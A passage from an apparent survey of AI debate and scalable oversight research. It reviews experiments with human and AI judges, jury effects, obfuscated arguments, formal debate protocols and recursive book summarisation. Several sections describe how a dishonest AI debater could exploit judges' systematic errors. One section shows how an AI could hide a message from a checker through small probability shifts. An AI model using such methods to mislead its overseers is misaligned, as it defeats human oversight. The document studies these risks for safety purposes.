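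The same researchers reanalysed the conversations in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing further, and each extra exchange was associated with slightly lower odds of a right answer. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This would beat both the person and the model even if nobody noticed the model's mistakes, and the benefit would disappear once the model could answer every question the person could.

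Always agreeing with the model is a useful benchmark, but it provides no oversight because the person also approves every error. With a single adviser, the alternative is for the person to accept only what they have checked. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person tests a claim piece by piece and rejects it as soon as one check fails. In its example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule violates one requirement in twenty, 59 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. But if the person misreads 2 per cent of the entries, a perfect schedule has only a 30 per cent chance of passing all 59. Adding checks therefore makes the person more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one.

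### People who already have an opinion

People have firm beliefs about vaccines, but not about the plot of an obscure story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. GPT-4o played either the two debaters or the single consultant.

Judges were between 4 and 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and reached 70.1 per cent accuracy on the COVID-19 claims. On those claims, debate's advantage was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics. A direct test of whether debate affected the two groups differently was inconclusive, but there is no sign that debate helped people with more mistaken beliefs more than it helped others.

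Debaters and consultants both relied mainly on evidence. Debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims, and consultants on about half. Appeals to emotion were rare. The debaters had not been trained against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would fare against a model that had learned which appeals work.

Carro and colleagues studied prior beliefs with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. In each condition, about half the participants started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

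Participants chose between two such statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Each person judged a single debate. The debaters' only advantage was knowing more about the subject; they had no secret text. In the consultancy condition, the participant questioned one adviser for the same number of rounds.

| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
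|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

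Each of the first five rows shows a separate group of people. The researchers produced the two voting rows by reanalysing answers from the debate and discussion groups.

The third row shows results from a test of whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. After a debate about policy in the 1970s, participants had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was almost the same as after a debate on that claim itself. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers, but the result is too uncertain to be confident of that. The plausible range for this group's accuracy is 49 to 67 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

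### What a 57.6 per cent judge can teach

Debate changed many more beliefs from wrong to right than the reverse, and the result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, which oversight should avoid.

The size of the gain is less certain. Three groups each began by answering, reading a debate and answering again. Their accuracy rose by 16, 11 and 4 points, so the headline figure is the largest gain and the average is about 10. The group that gained 16 points also started well below 50 per cent, so its members would have gained almost 9 points by tossing a coin.

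The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. With a group this small, the margin of error around 57.6 per cent is about 10 points either way, so the experiment shows that people did better after the debate than before it, but not that they did better than chance.

As a training signal, such verdicts are weak. If both sides are equally likely to be right beforehand, a verdict that is correct with probability p gives this many bits of information about which side is right:

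$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Verdicts that are right | Information per verdict | Judges needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 0.017 bits | About 115 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 9 |
| 84% | 0.37 bits | 5 |

By this measure, one verdict from Michael and colleagues' judges is equivalent to about 22 from Carro and colleagues' judges, though the two tasks are very different. The last column also assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which they don't.

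Judges who are often wrong can still train a model to be honest if their mistakes are random. If honest debaters win 57.6 per cent of debates and liars win 42.4 per cent, honesty earns more reward over thousands of debates, and training will eventually favour it. But training will also reinforce any mistake that judges make consistently. If they usually sided with the liar in debates about supersonic aircraft, for example, a model could learn to lie about that subject while telling the truth about most others.

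Developers might get a better signal by discarding verdicts that judges are unsure about. Carro and colleagues pooled the final answers of people who had read a debate on the claim they were judging and found that 61.3 per cent were right. Of the answers given with a stated confidence of at least 85 per cent, 75 per cent were right, but these made up only 27.6 per cent of the total.

### When the judge is another AI

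In a large training run, models would have to judge most debates, so Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to several AI judges. With no instructions about what to believe, the judges scored as follows.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
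| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already had the facts, so they could learn little from a debate and could switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading it.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told the models what to believe. Debate then made some models more accurate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept the belief it was given. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent afterwards, and when it was true, accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent. Carro and colleagues caution that a model told to hold a view may just be following that instruction, so its behaviour may not resemble a stubborn person's.

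Rahman and colleagues had more success with role-play. GPT-4o judges that took on the age, politics and beliefs of real participants were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew these details, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people themselves. But they agreed with the people they imitated only about two-thirds of the time. Two judges with those accuracy rates would agree about 61 per cent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the imitation captured little of how particular people judge.

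Elasky and colleagues give the clearest account of when debate helps an AI judge. Their judges decided whether a stronger model's answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle was correct, and could see the problem and the answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model read the answer and said whether it agreed, and each side argued for its real opinion. In open consultancy, only the model that wrote the answer spoke.

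They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong answers. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 has 90 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. A judge who rejects eight of the ten wrong answers, but also 17 right ones, is much more useful for training and has a macro-F1 of 0.67, even though their accuracy is only 81 per cent.

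| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

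The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as evidence and do less checking of its own than when there was no critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models. Stronger models also did better on both counts, so the effects of the two conditions are hard to separate from general ability.

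The back-and-forth of debate added little here. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full exchange on 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant worked less well than debate, so an independent check seems to matter more than extra argument. Rebuttals may still be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

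### Juries and shared mistakes

Combining the votes of several judges can give a more accurate verdict than relying on one. The best method in Carro and colleagues' data weights each vote by the judge's confidence, so one person who is 90 per cent sure would outvote two who are 40 per cent sure. This method reached the 65.3 per cent accuracy shown in the table of human results. The same judges were individually right about 61 per cent of the time after debate, so weighting by confidence added roughly 4 points, while a simple majority added about 1.

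*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain in a different task, where people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority of the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6 per cent of the time. A majority of five such raters would have been right about 90 per cent of the time if they had erred independently and the sentences had been equally hard, so raters evidently tend to get the same sentences wrong.

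AI judges share even more of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61 per cent, 0.06 percentage points above the best single model. When the models discussed their verdicts in a group, no group did better than its strongest member.

Discussion can make panels of judges less accurate by putting pressure on the minority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel didn't have to agree, and 54 per cent of the time when it did. Judges in the majority changed theirs 8 per cent of the time when agreement was optional and 5 per cent when it was required. Minority judges who started from the true belief were more confident than those who started from the false one, but they gave in more often. Forcing a consensus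 lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

Panels of seven drawn from different models, each with a different persona, did improve with discussion, from 58 to 64 per cent. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it is unclear which helped. Among people, discussion made almost no difference once everyone had read the debate.

Adding more judges doesn't help when they all have the same blind spot. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the three argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting systematic errors in human judgement, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

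Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them towards, not how they perform on average. Every experiment described here assigned the questions, and most assigned the answers too, so the results show only average performance.

### The questions from 2019

Of Irving and Askell's questions, the first, how well people judge without training, now has the most evidence. The answer depends on the task. Ordinary people can follow a debate about a hidden text well, but on unfamiliar science they do only a little better than guessing. It is much less clear whether researchers can find the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for. Confidence helps to identify good verdicts, but to find good judges researchers need to watch the same people over many debates, and Carro and colleagues' participants judged only one each.

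There is hardly any evidence on whether skill at judging debates transfers between subjects. The test with supersonic flights measured whether a corrected belief spreads to related claims, not whether someone who judges debates about aviation well would also judge debates about medicine or law well.

Training might help judges, though none of these studies compared trained judges with untrained ones. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond. A short course could warn people about that. Jain and colleagues found that fact-checkers improved with practice and that AI assistance then stopped helping them. Assistance that showed the AI's own verdict became harmful. A method that suits beginners may therefore need to change as judges get better.

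The evidence favours having group members vote separately rather than talk first, at least when the members are similar. UK AISI had listed weighting by confidence among its open problems, and Carro and colleagues' result is early evidence in its favour. The remaining two questions, about wording and restricting what debaters may say, are still largely untested. Several experiments limited the length of arguments or marked genuine quotations, but they did so for every judge, so we cannot tell how much those rules helped.

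## What if nobody can find the flaw in a long argument?

A debate can reach the wrong result even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often cause this in debates between people, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution, and thought it might be an important limit on both debate and amplification.

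### Debates about physics

In the experiments, people debated physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, in front of a judge who knew little physics. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions correctly on a short test of careful reasoning and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters had several tactics that better rules could counter:

- They could avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from their weak points. Barnes and Christiano made both sides state a set of claims in each round and then continue with one disputed claim.
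- They could make claims that were all true but misleading together. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.
- They could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the speaker that didn't know how the debate had continued. Nobody can copy a person, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead.
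- They could overstate their confidence. If something is 98 per cent likely and a liar says 99.99 per cent, the liar's number looks better 98 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

None of these rules stopped a dishonest debater who gave a long argument in which almost every step was true. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

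A liar can also say that a long honest argument probably contains a mistake. So whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees two debaters disagree about whether a complicated argument is probably sound. Examining a step rarely helps the judge tell which kind of argument it is, because every step in an honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps in a dishonest one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were complicated too. In each of two examples, the researchers had written out about 30 pieces, which was less than half of the tree. To side with the honest debater on a single piece, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

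This evidence comes from a small group of people and one subject. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically.

### A number that must have factors

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer-security company published as a challenge. Mathematicians know that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody had found those numbers when Barnes and Christiano wrote about it.

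We can know this because some tests detect composite numbers without finding their factors. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of this test work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

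Suppose a liar says that RSA-2048 has no smaller factors. The liar splits the range of possible factors at some number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater has run the test, so they know that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If they could always tell, they could keep halving the range and find the smaller factor in about a thousand rounds, but nobody knows a way to factor the number that fast on an ordinary computer.

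The honest debater offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts, a mathematical lemma and an argument that the test works if the lemma is true. The liar replies that one part must be wrong, though it is impossible to say which. The debate can follow either part until the two sides disagree about a single step, and the judge will nearly always find that this step is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so the liar's failure to find a mistake is much stronger evidence than the honest debater's failure to find a factor. This distinction was harder to draw in physics. An expert who has solved many similar problems may distrust an argument because its approach seems likely to get messy. That can be a good reason, but it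 is hard to convey to a judge without that experience.

### How many steps would someone have to check?

If the debaters can't say where to look, the judge can pick steps at random. When a share *f* of the steps is flawed and the judge checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one flaw is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

The formula is accurate when the judge checks only a small part of the argument. The middle column of the table below shows its results for an argument with 10,000 steps. The last column is for a judge who never checks the same step twice, which makes a large difference when the judge makes many checks.

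| Flawed steps | Chance that 100 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 63% | 300 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 30 |

If a long argument has only one flaw, the judge has to read nearly all of it to be confident of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. Short arguments meet this condition because someone can check every step. So do robust arguments, which stay correct unless many steps are wrong. For example, suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of the argument's 10,000 steps are flawed. If the judge checks 300 random steps and finds no flaw, there is good reason to believe the conclusion.

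They add that developers who can run that many checks don't need an elaborate debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. They also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

### When debaters have limited computation

The 2018 theorem about PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the same in their result about judges who read only a few bits of a debate.

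Barnes and Christiano hoped that a model with limited computing power could use its own concepts to find the few places that mattered in an enormous argument, without writing out the rest. They later decided this was too optimistic. They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. For these problems, a debater can write down a complete argument of manageable length, and a fast judge who may make random choices can check it.

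This matters because experts know much more than they can prove to a layperson. An expert may be justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer because of years of experience. An argument for that answer that a layperson could check step by step might be extremely long, and its structure might have nothing to do with how the expert thinks. The expert's knowledge would then not help to find a mistake in it. A model that has learned from vast amounts of data could be in the same position.

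In amplification, the equivalent failure is a decomposition that contains questions the model can't answer. For example, someone asks whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of several ranges, and copies of the model answer "no" each time because that is nearly always right. The combined answer is wrong, although every step looks reasonable. Barnes told a reader that people can't always distinguish such a tree of questions from a good one without expanding the whole tree. Asking each question repeatedly and taking a majority vote helps with random mistakes but not with this problem, because every copy lacks the same knowledge.

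### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a game in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation. For example, Alice has to justify a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. She writes out her entire justification in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads the justification and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step.

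Bob can see every step of the argument, so he can find the flaw by predicting what a person would say about each one. If the argument has T steps, the honest side's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, which is little more than the work of solving the problem directly. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

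The game also stops Alice from choosing the outcomes of random steps, a problem that the 2018 paper left open. She states the probability of a "yes", and both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice says 70 per cent and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47, which becomes 0.47. This is below 0.7, so the outcome is "yes". Neither debater can control the result alone, and Bob can challenge the stated probability.

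A fixed number of judgements can still be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out this version with explicit constants. When Bob challenges a probability that depends on human judgement, the judge collects at least 192 × 150² × log 100 samples, or about 20 million. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

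The greater limitation is that Alice has to write everything down. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Debate was attractive mainly because the two sides could skip most of the argument and go straight to the disputed part. The game avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up this shortcut, so it can't handle questions where the human-readable argument is too long to write. In a talk on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the researchers listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

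### Putting a probability on each part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; a revision of a 2025 paper) returns to splitting questions but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in the next round. At the last level, a person gives the answer.

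Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides a mistake among ten smaller claims, he will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little unless she can find a claim he has badly misjudged, whereas in the original game Bob lost if he couldn't find her mistake.

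Code review works similarly. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often still tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the programmer supplies enough tests, the reviewer can approve the code even though no single test proves it correct.

An honest Alice needs protection from a Bob who gives misleading estimates. If he puts her true claim at 50 per cent, she picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Either he keeps giving bad estimates until a person's answer shows that he is wrong, or he gives accurate ones that contradict his earlier estimate. The rewards grow at each level, so Alice gains more by catching him than she lost earlier.

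This fails if Bob can spread his error so thinly that Alice can't benefit from it. Suppose her conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and they all are. Bob says that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is only 1 percentage point too low, but if he were right that one is false, the conclusion would certainly be false.

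Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the overall answer may change with a probability of at most ρ times ε:

$$\Pr[\text{overall answer changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low ρ means a stable argument. For the 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. If the claim is instead that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, then a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of the total, would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Picking that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25 per cent chance of being overturned and is certain to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

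Stability is needed only for an honest Alice to win. Without it, a suitable Bob can still beat a lying Alice on average. But an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments may lose too, because the game provides no way to tell her from a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

The guarantee also holds only on average over a range of questions, so some individual answers may be wrong. It assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy after she has settled on it. To prove that a good enough Bob exists, the researchers use a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find such a Bob another way. The proof's bound on Bob's work also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

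The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision uses their definition.

### Was keeping liars out the hard part?

Barnes admired the formal work but thought it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. People can always keep liars from winning by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. She and Christiano had posed the problem of telling arguments with a hidden flaw from honest ones that look the same, and she thought the new game didn't solve their original examples.

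Another participant replied that the result should matter to anyone who had feared that obfuscation would let false claims win. That is fair, since failing to endorse some true answers is much less dangerous than endorsing false ones. But Barnes's objection still holds, because this game won't reward the AI for proposing the best plan for a city's transit system if that plan depends on an unstable argument.

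One of Barnes's two hopes is that the problem may be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to make for most claims or because most true claims have a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. There are clear exceptions, though they may be unusual. For example, a model that learns to translate between two languages without ever seeing translated examples might translate well but have no short argument for why a sentence means what it does.

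She also hopes for a game that shows when debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, mathematicians reading the proof of a primality test would probably spot a false lemma. With such a game, the judge could trust a long and fragile proof because competent critics had found nothing wrong. None of the games described here does this.

Only experiments can show how common the problem is. A participant in the same discussion said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

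### A simpler game for the same problems

In October 2026 four of the prover-estimator researchers replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler task. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a game in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

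Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical method, when in fact most don't. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from those she counted as favourable, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a misreported one. If she had said that 50 out of 99 papers supported the method, one misreported paper would be enough to reverse the result, and Bob could object that the argument was too sensitive to a single error.

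He only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, not which part is false. In general, he picks subclaims with probabilities that give him at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false one. After *d* levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows what this means for three levels with 99 subclaims in each split, if the rules allowed arguments this sensitive.

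| What Alice's conclusion requires | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and she says two-thirds are favourable | About 4 | 1 in 64 |
| A majority, and she says 50 of 99 are favourable | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Every subclaim must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

In the first case, about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of exposing the lie, although the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. In the last case, a debate is no more likely to expose the lie than choosing an endpoint at random.

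Mathematical proofs usually resemble the last case. Suppose Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half ten times. Both halves must be right at each split, so ρ is 2, and the chance of catching one bad step is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Debate is then no better than checking a step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving such claims to Lean, software that checks formal proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This would work only if most important questions fall clearly into one of those two kinds.

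The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to every question, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. That should make training easier, because Bob doesn't need a different strategy for each one Alice might use.

Li and colleagues also prove that no game of this kind can do much better. If debaters and judges can ask for human judgements but can't inspect how people reach them, any method needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the entire tree. To handle more sensitive arguments, researchers would need another assumption, perhaps about how human judgement works.

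Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition without an opponent. They object that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. In their alternative, a single AI proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks the human judgements it relies on. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong. They cite a proof by other researchers that no such method works for every computation, because when an answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

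Their method still requires everyone to agree in advance on an exact description of the computation, whereas debaters can split a question as they go. But it shows that the need for robust arguments comes from checking only a small part of something large, not from having two debaters. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rewording a question or asking several people, which helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

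### A correct verdict can carry a hidden message

All these games aim at a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues, writing in September 2026, argue that a correct verdict isn't enough to make the whole interaction safe. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. One of them, Alice, can prove this in many ways. If she wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew, she can choose the evidence that points to neglected repairs. She wins honestly, using only accurate statements, but the judge may leave believing that the crew is at fault, which nobody asked about or checked.

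Holland and colleagues work out a version of this for the game with random outcomes. Alice shifts each probability she reports slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, Bob's checks don't catch them and her chance of winning hardly changes. Over T rounds with shifts of size Δ, the information the transcript contains about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed.

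With the constants in their proof, shifts below about 1 in 2,400 are safe for Alice. With shifts of that size, a debate would need on the order of millions of rounds to reveal most of a yes-or-no fact. The choice of evidence about the bridge could have a much quicker effect, but the mathematics doesn't cover it. The researchers also measure only what someone could infer from the transcript, not whether a judge would notice it or change their mind.

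One proposed partial remedy is to let Bob also challenge Alice's reports over a run of recent rounds, so that small shifts in the same direction add up to something he can detect. A run four times as long lets him detect shifts half as large. This gives the judge more to check, and it works only against this way of hiding information. Guarding against an AI that selects true but slanted evidence would require a different safeguard.

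### Learning the answer from the judge

Nearly all this theory is about which answers a judge could verify if the debaters played well. In November 2026 Lechner and colleagues argued that theorists should instead study how debaters learn the right answers in the first place. They think future AI's main advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than from being able to solve extremely hard computational problems. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve a problem that is very hard in general. Lechner and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

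Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar view in 2020. They thought debate was suited to knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, as opposed to knowledge that comes from patterns in data.

A focus on learning changes how developers should score the debaters. In the usual theory, a strategy's score is how often it loses in the worst case. Bob's worst case is that Alice always has a true answer and a perfect argument, so he loses every time, whatever he says. This measure therefore rates all of Bob's strategies equally, including agreeing with everything.

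Lechner and colleagues show the harm with a single, repeated yes-or-no question. In a quarter of cases, Alice starts with the wrong answer and a weak argument for it. If Bob plays along, the judge accepts the answer, and Alice repeats it forever. If the scoring ignores rounds that Bob couldn't have won, his best strategy is to challenge her every time, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right answer and a sound argument. But in their example where cooperating debaters learn and opponents don't, opponents who follow the improved scoring can still be wrong half the time. These are tiny artificial games, so they don't show how often real models would fail this way.

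## What happened when models were trained in these ways?

Researchers have trained language models on judgements that people made with AI help, and on the verdicts of debates. The models usually improved modestly. In the debate experiments, another model replaced the human judge.

### Summarising a book the judges haven't read

To judge a summary of a novel, a person normally has to read the novel, which takes many hours. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books with feedback from people who had not read them. The method works upwards from the text:

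1. A program cuts the book into passages short enough for the model, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.
2. The model summarises each passage. It can also see its summaries of earlier passages.
3. The program joins neighbouring summaries, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarises the result.
4. Step 3 repeats until there is one summary of the whole book.

If each round cuts the text to a seventh of its length, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then fewer than 300.

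People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries the model had written. A reward model learned from these choices, as in the backflip experiment. At the lowest level, people compared each summary with a passage from the book. At higher levels, they compared the new summary only with the joined summaries. In the example above, someone judging the final summary would read 2,000 words instead of 100,000. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

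OpenAI tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data had been collected. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), 6 was about the average for summaries written by people. The model's average was much lower, and its summaries often read like lists of events.

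Some of the model's mistakes came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person judging the next level up would see only the mistaken summary, so they would have no reason to object when the model repeated the error. Anyone who doubted the claim could trace it back to the original passage, but this wasn't part of the judging task.

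Such errors add up, and whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Training on every level also worked no better than training on just the opening passages and the first summary that joined them. One possible reason is that the model's lower-level summaries change whenever it improves, so its input at the higher levels is unfamiliar.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification. Their experiment tests whether people can judge a large task with help from a model's work on smaller ones. A fixed program splits the book, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person can find the right subquestions. It also omits the final distillation step, in which a model would learn to summarise a whole book directly. That step would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, because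 most of the work is in summarising the original passages.

### Helping people to evaluate

The book experiment is also an example of recursive reward modelling, which builds on an idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) explains that people train the first agent by ordinary reward modelling, without help. That agent then helps them give feedback to the next one, which works on a harder task.

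For the transit system, people might first train one agent to forecast passenger numbers and another to estimate building costs. They could check both against existing lines. They would then use the two agents' figures to rate complete designs from a third agent.

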